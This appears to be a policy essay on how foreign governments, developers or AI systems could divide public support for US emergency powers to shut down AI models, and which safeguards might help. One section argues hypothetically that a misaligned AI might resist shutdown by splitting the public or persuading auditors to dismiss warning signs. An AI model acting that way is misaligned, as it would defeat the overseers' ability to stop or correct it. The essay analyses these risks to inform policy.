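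Raising a wedge issue can also backfire. Barry Goldwater used race to win over southern Democrats in the 1964 presidential election, and two political scientists later judged that he had probably done his party more harm than good. A politician risks losing his own supporters and offending future allies, but a foreign government has no American voters to lose, so it can attack from both sides of the issue at once.

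A wedge therefore needs a coalition whose members disagree on an issue, leaders who would rather not discuss it, and someone who gains by raising it.

### Why the question of who decides suits a divider

The coalition behind AI emergency measures has a disagreement that a hostile actor could exploit. It includes people who fear that AI could kill everyone, people who distrust technology companies and people who worry about national security. They agree that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous system, but they have never had to agree on who should have that power.

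Its leaders say much more about the danger than about the official who would give the order. Ted Lieu's 86 percent poll figure, for example, does not cover that official. Even groups that exist to influence AI policy often avoid mentioning AI to voters. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that two rival groups spent more than $50 million through affiliated political committees in nearly 50 races in the 2026 midterms, mostly on advertisements that did not mention AI.

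Several actors could gain by pushing the public to take sides on AI emergency powers. A foreign government might want American rules to stall, and a developer might want to avoid an order against its own product.

A hostile actor would find it easier to raise doubts about who would control AI emergency powers than to persuade people who fear AI that it is safe. A Democrat may want the government to have these powers but not want a Trump appointee to use them. A Republican may trust the present Secretary of Homeland Security but worry about the next Democratic one. The hostile actor could make each argument to the audience it suits without saying anything false, since the Commerce Department did withhold its reasons in June 2026.

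Suppose two parties have equal numbers of voters, and an emergency measure has the support of 90 percent of the first party and 82 percent of the second. A message about unaccountable power then turns away 30 percent of the measure's supporters in the second party and nobody in the first. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| First party's support | 90% | 90% |
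| Second party's support | 82% | 57% |
| Support among all voters | 86% | 74% |
| Gap between the parties | 8 points | 33 points |

The second party's support falls to 57 percent (70 percent of 82 is 57.4). Almost three-quarters of all voters still support the measure, so a newspaper could fairly report that it remains popular, but the two parties no longer agree about it.

If the message instead works equally well on both parties, support falls to 63 percent in the first party and 57 percent in the second, or about 60 percent overall, and the gap shrinks to less than 6 points. The measure loses more support this way, but it does not become a partisan issue.

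A party gap matters because legislators answer to their own voters. Before the message, 18 percent of the second party's voters did not support the measure. Afterwards, 43 percent did not, and a primary challenger could appeal to them against a member of Congress who voted for it. Even with their new Senate majority, Democrats could need up to four Republican votes to get a shutdown law past a filibuster. A hostile actor could block the law without changing the national majority's mind if it made those votes too risky to cast.

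### Pandemic powers after 2020

The nearest precedent is the fight over public health powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governors and health officials used emergency powers to close schools and businesses and to require masks. Many state legislatures then cut those powers back.

Counts of the new laws differ because researchers counted different things. The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University looked only at limits on emergency orders by governors and state health officials. Legislators in 48 states proposed such limits in 2021, and 21 states had them in force by May 2022. A broader Kaiser Health News review of public health powers found that at least 26 states had permanently weakened them by September 2021, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021).

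Some of these laws changed who decides, by making emergency orders expire sooner or letting the legislature end them. Others limited what anyone in the executive could decide. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that Florida, Oklahoma and Texas pulled back the authority to require masks, and that Kansas and Utah restricted quarantine and isolation. Many people evidently objected to the rules themselves, since a vote on each mask rule would have satisfied those who objected only to being left out of the decision.

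Republican legislators led most of these efforts, but Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021) also lists New York and New Jersey among the states that limited their governors' emergency powers in the first half of 2021. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in both states. A complaint about procedure can therefore appeal to legislators in the governor's own party who share many of his aims.

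The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) argued that many of these laws would significantly weaken the response to future pandemics. Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, told NPR that they would restrict what many officials could do. James Hodge, a public health law scholar at Arizona State University, disagreed, saying he was "fine" with more accountability for some of the most restrictive measures a government can take. Because he works in public health law, his view is hard to dismiss as hostility to public health.

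The comparison with AI is limited because pandemic rules affected almost every household and lasted for months, while the Commerce Department's order was brief and affected only the users of two AI models. A long shutdown of software that hospitals, schools and offices rely on would be much more like the pandemic, and might provoke a similar backlash even if nobody tried to cause one.

### The World Health Organization's emergency rules

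An international version of the same quarrel followed. In 2024 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed by consensus to amend the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries respond to diseases that cross borders. The amendments created a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious threats (New India Abroad, 2025).

President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO in January 2025. The State Department said the amendments would have bound the country despite its withdrawal, according to RTHK's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025). On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. formally rejected the amendments. They said the changes risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". Italy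 also rejected the amendments, according to the Italian news agency 9Colonne.

A government can reasonably object to this, since a country that accepts binding rules does give up some freedom. But the Department of Health and Human Services' press release on the decision, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), also claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. The WHO would not have that power, because the regulations define its emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. A government can ignore a recommendation to close its borders or schools.

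The amendments took effect for most other countries in September 2025, and the American withdrawal from the WHO became final in January 2026. The WHO's members had also adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they postponed signing it until they could agree on an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The United States has joined neither the amendments nor the agreement.

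An international agreement to shut down dangerous AI systems would be open to the same attack. Some Americans would trust their own government with that power but would not want a foreign body to have any part in using it. Opponents could start from that real concern and exaggerate what the agreement allowed, as happened with the lockdown claim.

### Sincere anger and organised amplification

Parents were angry about closed schools before lobbyists contacted them, but organised groups helped turn that anger into law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, wrote a model bill to restrict emergency powers. That model appears to have inspired dozens of state bills, according to the Kaiser Health News review republished by Truthout. One North Dakota bill used similar language, and the state had no health director to argue against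 it because three had resigned in 2020.

Copying a model bill does not show that a legislator is insincere, since he may be as angry as the parents who elected him. People's responses to a government remedy reveal more about their motives. Once the law requires the legislature to vote on school closures, a parent who wanted that vote has what she asked for, while someone trying to divide the public gains from the quarrel itself and will look for another way to continue it. This test is too slow to help an official who has to respond to a wave of hostile messages in the middle of an emergency.

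Investigators can sometimes establish more quickly that accounts are fake or coordinated. The public then knows who sent a message but not whether it is true. If a foreign government used fake accounts to complain that the Commerce Department had kept its legal basis secret, the complaint would still be accurate.

### What a foreign campaign achieved in 2016

The best-known foreign attempt to divide Americans probably changed very few minds. Before the 2016 presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. US government reports concluded that the campaign aimed to deepen political divisions and to help Donald Trump.

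Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, compared the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans with the same people's survey answers from April to October 2016. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

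The posts also reached mostly people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. To break up support for an AI emergency measure, a hostile actor would need to reach people who support the measure but have doubts, and the Russian accounts mostly failed to reach voters like that.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views on eight policy issues, come to see the two candidates as further apart, or changed their vote. They found no meaningful relationship with any of these. The estimated effect on the vote was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a plausible range from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The result on how far apart the candidates seemed is the most relevant to an actor trying to split the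 public, because it measures division rather than support for one side.

The study does not prove that such campaigns never work. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and the researchers could see which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people read. They examined only Twitter, so they could not measure the effect of posts on other platforms or of stolen emails. People may also come to dislike their opponents more without thinking that the candidates' policies have moved apart.

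### What AI persuasion adds

The Russian accounts relied on short posts that most people scrolled past. An AI system can hold a long conversation with each person and answer their particular doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing how well this works, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

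In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems changed opinions more than any of these groups did, moving ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

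The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems gave. They wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the advantage disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

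Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted the same people again five to ten months later. In this group, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

These results suggest roughly what it would take to produce the 30 percent loss in the two-party illustration. Suppose 48 percent of the measure's supporters in the second party would change sides after such a conversation. This assumption favors the divider, because some people in the experiments would have changed their answers anyway. Even so, to turn away 30 percent of the supporters, the divider would have to talk to more than six in ten of them for about a quarter of an hour each. If the loss faded as quickly as the average effect did, support in the second party would be back above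 78 percent within ten months.

Reaching that many people is the hardest part. The participants were paid volunteers, but most voters would ignore a long political message from a stranger. Social media companies and phone networks also block some fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters, but we can infer little from that about how many voters reply.

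The fading of persuasion matters more for some decisions than for others. A bill like the AI Kill Switch Act spends months in committee, so a divider would have to keep persuading people until the vote. A shutdown order may last only a few days, and a week-long change in opinion could be enough to make officials withdraw it. But a divider who waited for the order would have very little time to find an audience.

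Companies that run general-purpose chatbots already have an audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer facing an emergency order would have an interest in how its chatbot described that order, and users might never know if the answers had been adjusted.

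### A misaligned AI as the divider

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. People who study AI risk have long expected that such a system might manipulate humans. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that could help an advanced AI gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that misaligned systems might use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them.

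The argument that such a system might act as a divider has three steps:

1. Whatever the system is trying to achieve, it will usually have a better chance if it keeps running.
2. A power to shut it down quickly is therefore an obstacle, and the system has a reason to weaken that power or delay its use.
3. Delay does not require anyone to believe that the system is safe. It is enough that the people who want to stop it cannot agree on who may give the order.

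The third step makes the argument more worrying than the familiar scenario of an AI that talks people out of acting against it, because the system could succeed while most people still thought it dangerous. But this would also be difficult, since the system would have to understand the politics of a particular coalition, reach a large number of people and avoid being noticed by its operator, probably for months.

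A hostile actor might do better to persuade a few people in key positions than to split the public. The AI systems in the experiments were most persuasive in long written exchanges with someone willing to read them, which is much closer to how auditors work than to how voters spend their time. If an auditor decides that a warning sign is harmless, no official hears about it and the emergency procedure never begins. Anyone worried about misaligned AI should perhaps worry about auditors being persuaded before worrying about the electorate.

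Hackenburg and colleagues chose the positions in their experiments and instructed the AI systems to argue for them. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can persuade people when told to, but not that a system would decide to do so by itself. The researchers do not report a case of an AI system dividing the public for its own purposes, and the AI systems that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to influence voters.

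### Whether another issue would divide people better

A hostile actor might divide the public more effectively by arguing about jobs or China than about procedure. In the Swedish experiments, people cared more about the result than about who had made the decision. Most voters have never thought about the powers of the Secretary of Homeland Security, though they do think about whether they will have a job next year.

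Candidates in 2026 seem to have reached the same conclusion. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living, according to Curi. Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* cites a report in The Atlantic in which Democratic strategists called data centres a top wedge issue for normally loyal Republicans. The strategists had an interest in praising their own plan, but campaigns were also willing to spend money on it, broadcasting hundreds of advertisements against data centres in two months, according to the same article.

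An issue that splits Republicans will not necessarily split the people who support emergency powers. Anger about data centres sets some Republican voters against Trump, but it also unites people who are wary of AI for different reasons, so a hostile actor who wanted to weaken controls on AI would have little use for it. Concern about jobs could raise or lower support for emergency powers, since workers who expect AI to replace them may welcome a shutdown, while those who rely on AI may not.

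China is a more serious threat to the coalition, because some members fear AI in general and others mainly fear Chinese AI. People in the second group could accept that a system was dangerous and still oppose switching it off because they feared China would get ahead. They would object just as strongly if Congress had approved the shutdown order by a large majority.

A hostile actor could combine complaints about officials with complaints about results. A campaign could say that an unelected official had given China the lead in AI, or had taken away a tool that people needed for their work. Opponents of pandemic rules combined the two kinds of complaint in much the same way.

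Strong party loyalty makes it hard to win voters one at a time, but it may also help the divider. If one party's leaders adopt the complaint about unaccountable power, many of their voters may follow them without ever seeing the divider's messages. That could produce the 33-point gap in the illustration with less effort than millions of conversations would take.

### The risk of blaming a divider

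Supporters of emergency powers may be tempted to blame the opposition on a foreign government or an AI. That would give critics new evidence for their complaint that a small group makes the decisions and treats any objection as a problem to manage. The resentment can last for years. The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations* reports that when Kennedy rejected the WHO amendments in 2025, he said they opened the door to the "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" of the pandemic.

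The accusation would also be unfair to most of its targets. By election day in 2016, between 75 and 80 percent of exposures to foreign influence accounts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users. Someone who passes on a message from a fake account may believe it, and may have believed it before seeing the message.

A hostile actor can benefit even from having its campaign exposed. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. Similarly, an official who announced that hostile accounts had turned the public against a shutdown order might divide people more than the accounts had.

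Officials sometimes need to warn the public about a real campaign. They can name the accounts and publish the evidence without suggesting that everyone who agrees with the posts has been duped. They would still have to answer the objection itself, which the Commerce Department could hardly have done in June 2026 while keeping its reasons secret.

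## Which safeguards answer the objections, and what they cost

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could have told the public which law it was using, what kind of danger it feared and when its order would end. This would not have helped attackers. Congress could require officials to disclose the same information with every such order.

Requiring officials to complete a step before they act delays their first action. Moving the step afterwards avoids that delay, but people who have lost access must wait until it is complete.

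### Reasons now, evidence later

A law could answer the objection to secrecy by requiring officials to publish a short statement with every order and to release the evidence on a fixed date. Security researchers already do something like this. Google's Project Zero, for example, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details.

A private letter like the one Anthropic received in June may suit a chip sale known only to the seller and the buyer, but it suits a shutdown less well because users around the world notice within hours and start guessing why.

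Even a short statement can help an attacker by confirming that a safeguard has failed. The risk was small in June because nobody could use the models after Anthropic switched them off. It would be larger if a model stayed available to some users while the company repaired it.

A divider could not use this safeguard to delay the first order, but could claim that officials are withholding the evidence to hide the real motive. A fixed release date limits how long that claim stays plausible. If officials need more time, a judge should decide whether to grant it, because officials who can extend their own deadline may never publish.

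### When explanations raise acceptance

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues tested whether people accept decisions more readily when they can see how the decisions were made. Participants read short accounts of representatives making a decision at a school. The accounts differed in how open the process was and whether the representatives explained themselves afterwards. Openness made people more willing to accept the procedure, but so did careful reasons given after a closed meeting.

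How much openness helps also depends on the subject of the decision. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), de Fine Licht found that openness did less good when officials had to weigh human life or well-being against money than when the choice was less troubling. Her earlier experiment on how health services set priorities, *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), suggested that openness can lower people's opinion of a decision. People who learn how officials chose between patients may be more disturbed than people who learn only the result.

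These experiments support publishing reasons after an emergency order, which is useful because officials can't hold an open meeting about a secret weakness. But an AI shutdown may resemble the health decisions more than the school ones, since officials might have to explain why they cut off a tool that hospitals were using. The company would also offer a competing explanation, as it did in June.

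### Europe's trade talks in the open

The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed agreement between the EU and the United States, is a larger test of openness. When talks began in July 2013, the Commission kept its negotiating mandate and proposals private. Opponents campaigned against the secrecy, weaker food standards and tribunals where foreign investors could sue governments. A 2014 consultation on the tribunals drew almost 150,000 replies, most sent through campaign groups' websites.

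The EU then became much more open. Its governments published the mandate in October 2014, and the Commission began publishing its legal proposals in January 2015. By the end of that year, every member of the European Parliament could read the combined drafts, including the American positions, in a secure room. The United States would not let the EU publish the American proposals.

Opposition to an agreement grew anyway, from 25 percent in the EU's Eurobarometer survey of November 2014 to 32 percent a year later, while support fell from 58 to 53 percent. Police estimated that 150,000 people marched against the agreement in Berlin in October 2015. Greenpeace leaked 248 pages of negotiating texts in May 2016, and the talks stopped after Donald Trump won the presidency.

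Support might have fallen further if the Commission had published nothing. But talks with Japan in the same years were more closed and met much less protest. Europeans knew more, or believed they knew more, about American food and corporate lawsuits. Many disliked what they expected from a deal with the United States, and publishing drafts could not reassure people who objected to the contents.

The EU's trade agreement with Canada, CETA, shows what happens when a legislature can reject an agreement as well as read it. The Commission published the full text in September 2014, after negotiators had finished it. Belgium's constitution required the federal government to get the consent of regional parliaments before signing. On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, voted 46 to 16 to refuse consent.

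Wallonia refused even though the text had been public for two years. Its leader, Paul Magnette, complained that others had ignored the region's concerns until the last moment, objected to the investor tribunals, and feared for farmers. The EU and Canada added a legally binding statement on how to interpret the agreement, and Belgium promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the tribunals were lawful. The EU and Canada signed on 30 October without rewriting the agreement. The court approved the tribunals in 2019.

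Wallonia's refusal delayed the signing of CETA by only a few days, and the region gained more in that time than it had from two years of access to the text. Defenders of insulated procedures can reply that a region with less than 1 percent of the EU's population nearly blocked an agreement for everyone else. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017. Opposition in legislatures outlasted the large protests. The French Senate voted against ratifying CETA in March 2024, and about ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025.

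The Commission structured its agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc led by Brazil and Argentina, so that no region could do what Wallonia had done. Negotiators finished in December 2024, and the Commission published the text within days. In September 2025 it proposed putting the trade provisions into a separate agreement that needed approval only from the EU's own institutions. National parliaments would still vote on the wider agreement, but the trade provisions could take effect without their approval.

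Farmers mainly objected to competition from South American beef and poultry. The split gave critics a procedural complaint as well, because it took away a vote that national parliaments had expected. Five governments, led by France, voted against the agreement in January 2026, but they were too few to block it, and the two blocs signed on 17 January. Four days later the European Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice whether the split and other terms were lawful. The Commission applied the trade agreement provisionally from May without waiting for the court's opinion or the Parliament's consent.

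Opposition to trade agreements did not ease once the EU became more open. Still, opponents of the Mercosur deal had grounds to object to the split, because the EU had addressed the complaint about secret texts and then weakened legislators' power to reject a deal.

### A mandate debated beforehand

Legislators who cannot amend a finished agreement may still be able to decide in advance what it should contain. Fast track was meant to let Congress do this. The 2015 law set 13 overall objectives and 21 principal ones, and required the administration to post its aims for each new negotiation online 30 days before talks began.

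Each chamber also had an advisory group, whose members were official advisers to the American delegation. Its core was five members of the chamber's trade committee, including at least two from the minority party. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president had to meet the group whenever a majority of its members asked. The group was also entitled to briefings on a fixed timetable, which became more frequent as talks neared their end.

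Congress followed its ordinary rules when it debated the law that contained these objectives. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators submitted 213 amendments to the main text but voted on only eight. They adopted two, one on currency and one making religious freedom a negotiating objective. The debate came too late for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, because the negotiators had nearly finished.

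For AI emergencies, the equivalent is a law that defines what counts as an emergency and what officials may do about it. The AI Kill Switch Act attempts this by specifying four kinds of incident. Writing the standard beforehand takes months but avoids delay during an emergency. However, legislators may fail to anticipate the emergency that occurs, leaving officials to wait or use another law. A divider's best chance to stall also comes before the emergency, while Congress is debating the law.

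### How often Congress withdrew fast track

A mandate means little if legislators cannot enforce it. Before the 2015 law passed, the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Can Congress Rescind Fast Track after Passing TPA?* called the law's disapproval procedure "a farce", because resolutions first had to get through the committees that handle trade. Each chamber could also use the quick procedure for only one disapproval resolution per agreement. A committee that favoured an agreement could therefore use up that one chance by first reporting a resolution about American laws against unfair imports, which would leave fast track in place.

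By July 2015 Congress had used fast track for 14 free trade agreements and two rounds of world trade talks. The clearest case of its withdrawal concerned the Colombia agreement and did not involve a disapproval resolution. President George W. Bush sent Congress the bill in April 2008 against the wishes of House Democratic leaders. Within days, the House voted 224 to 195 to change its own rules (Voteview, *110th Congress > House > Vote 1356*, 2008).

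The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1092* (2008) suspended only the parts of the Trade Act that forced committees to release the bill and that set a timetable for it to reach the floor. The ban on amendments remained. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Major Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2019), the president signed the bill for the Colombia agreement in October 2011, and the agreement took effect in May 2012.

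In the meantime, Colombia had promised stronger protection for workers and trade unionists. The withdrawal therefore gave critics time to bargain, but it delayed the agreement by more than three years. Such a delay may be acceptable for a trade agreement, but it would be far too long for a shutdown order that lasts days or weeks.

### Expiry and a vote open to amendment

Under an expiry rule, an order lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. American courts already follow a similar rule. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees.

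The June order had no expiry date. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as applying "[u]ntil further notice". Opponents in Congress need enough votes to override a veto to end such an order, the same hurdle they faced with Trump's tariffs. If an order expires unless Congress renews it, a majority in either chamber can end it by voting against renewal.

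Renewal must require a vote in Congress, because a president's signature is too easy to obtain. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

The vote should also allow amendments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that barring foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Suppose most legislators want to keep the public away from a dangerous model but let those researchers back in. If they can only accept or reject the order, they must either keep the researchers out or let everyone back in.

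The drawback is that a real danger may outlast the deadline. A company that expects an order to lapse in two weeks may put less effort into repairs, and a divider can make the order lapse just by stopping Congress from voting. Where the Senate's ordinary rules apply, 41 senators could do that. Congress could prevent this by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline, limiting debate and allowing only amendments about whom the order covers and how long it lasts. These are milder versions of fast track's restrictions, so even this safeguard requires some insulation from ordinary politics.

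### Who signs, who is told and who reviews

Voters elected neither Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the June letter, nor the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress could require the president's signature instead. The law on covert action already requires the president to approve each secret operation in writing. If there is no time, he can approve it first and sign within 48 hours.

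Having the president sign a shutdown order gives voters someone to blame and should delay the shutdown by minutes or hours. It would not have settled suspicions about the June order, though, because Trump himself had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It might also help an actor trying to divide Americans, since many would judge a shutdown by what they think of the president who signed it.

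Giving the minority party access to the evidence would answer some of that suspicion. The covert action law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight members of Congress, four from each party. The same eight could see the evidence for an AI order on the day it takes effect. Sharing secrets with them could lead to a leak, but it would not delay the order.

The minority could also have the right to force a vote. The Democrats' Right Track bill of 2015 set the threshold at a third of each chamber, or 145 representatives and 34 senators. A united minority party could easily reach that threshold, but a few members seeking attention could not. One forced vote per order would give the minority a hearing without letting it stall Congress. Requiring the minority's consent before officials act would be a mistake, because a divider who persuaded a few party leaders could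 then stop the order altogether.

Court review is the best protection against an order based on a grudge. A judge can read secret evidence in private and ask whether it supports what the government did. US surveillance law offers a model. It lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. The AI Kill Switch Act would help a reviewing court by requiring the company to preserve the model and records of how it ran.

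A developer with good lawyers might use the courts to stall. To prevent this, the law could keep the order in force during the review and require a ruling within a week. A company wrongly shut down would then lose up to a week of business, and so would its customers. Congress could require the government to compensate them if it loses the case, though officials might then hesitate when they should act.

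### The June order with safeguards added

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter it received on the evening of Friday 12 June. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight. The table adds the safeguards discussed above to those events, with illustrative deadlines that are not taken from any bill.

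| Time | Safeguard | Would it delay the first shutdown? | Effect on whether the shutdown continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Congress passes a law defining an emergency | No | Gives a court a standard to apply |
| Friday, before the letter | The president signs, after advice from other departments | Yes, by minutes or hours | None |
| Friday evening | Eight congressional leaders see the evidence; the public gets the legal basis and a short reason | No | Opponents can start preparing a challenge |
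| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic receives full written reasons | No | The company can answer them or begin repairs |
| Friday 19 June | A court rules on the order | No | Could end or narrow it after a week |
| Friday 26 June | The order lapses unless Congress renews it | No | Could end or narrow it after two weeks |
| 10 September | The government releases the evidence | No | None, but the public can judge the decision |

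Only the president's signature and the advice from other departments would have delayed the shutdown. A few hours could matter during an attack, but in June officials seem to have had some time. By the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarises, they first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and sent the letter after the company refused. They could have consulted other departments during that exchange.

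Whether a safeguard has any effect depends on the length of its deadline. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, so a 30-day expiry on 12 July would have come too late to shorten it. A 14-day expiry would have fallen on 26 June, the day Commerce first let some partners use Mythos 5 again. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic could have waited until 11 August to go to court, six weeks after the shutdown ended.

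The same steps would carry much more risk if officials had to complete them before issuing an order. Forty-eight hours' notice would have left the models running until Sunday evening, a court ruling within a week until 19 June, and a 30-day public comment period until 12 July. Attackers could have used that time if the government was right that the technique produced a working cyber weapon, but waiting would have done little harm if Anthropic was right that the weakness was minor. Officials have to act before anyone knows which account is correct, so most of the safeguards belong after the order.

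### Whether the complaints would stop

The best argument for agreeing on safeguards before a crisis is that neither party knows who will be in power when it comes. Members of both parties who distrust the other side's appointees can therefore vote for the same clause on court review. Once the government has issued an order, each side knows who gains from any delay, and even a sensible proposal looks like an attempt to help or hurt the company involved.

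The safeguards would probably satisfy some critics of the June order. Anthropic's chief executive accepted the power itself, and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". They could still dispute a particular shutdown but would have less reason to dispute the government's right to order one.

Other opponents object to the shutdown power itself. Adam Thierer told Reason that by most accounts the system that broke into Hugging Face had simply done what it was directed to do, and that the incident did not justify a government-mandated kill switch. The same article attributes the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States to years of approvals and paperwork. A court deadline would not answer that complaint, and more procedure might make the problem worse.

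People who oppose shutdowns on principle also have good reason to keep criticizing the procedure, because a procedural complaint can win over people who don't share their principle. If Congress requires published reasons, they can call the reasons too vague, and if a court reviews the evidence in private, they can object to the closed hearing. Some of these complaints will be correct, as the one about the Mercosur split was, so officials can't dismiss them just because of who makes them.

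The safeguards are more likely to influence people who support shutdown powers but distrust the officials who would use them. A divider needs to win those people over, and they have less reason to change sides if they know that an order will lapse in two weeks and that their own party's leaders have seen the evidence. No experiment has tested this with an AI shutdown. The Swedish research suggests that the effect would be modest for anyone who strongly dislikes the result.

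The safeguards would also have to cover the export laws, which officials could still use after Congress passed a new AI law. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic order. He said no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).
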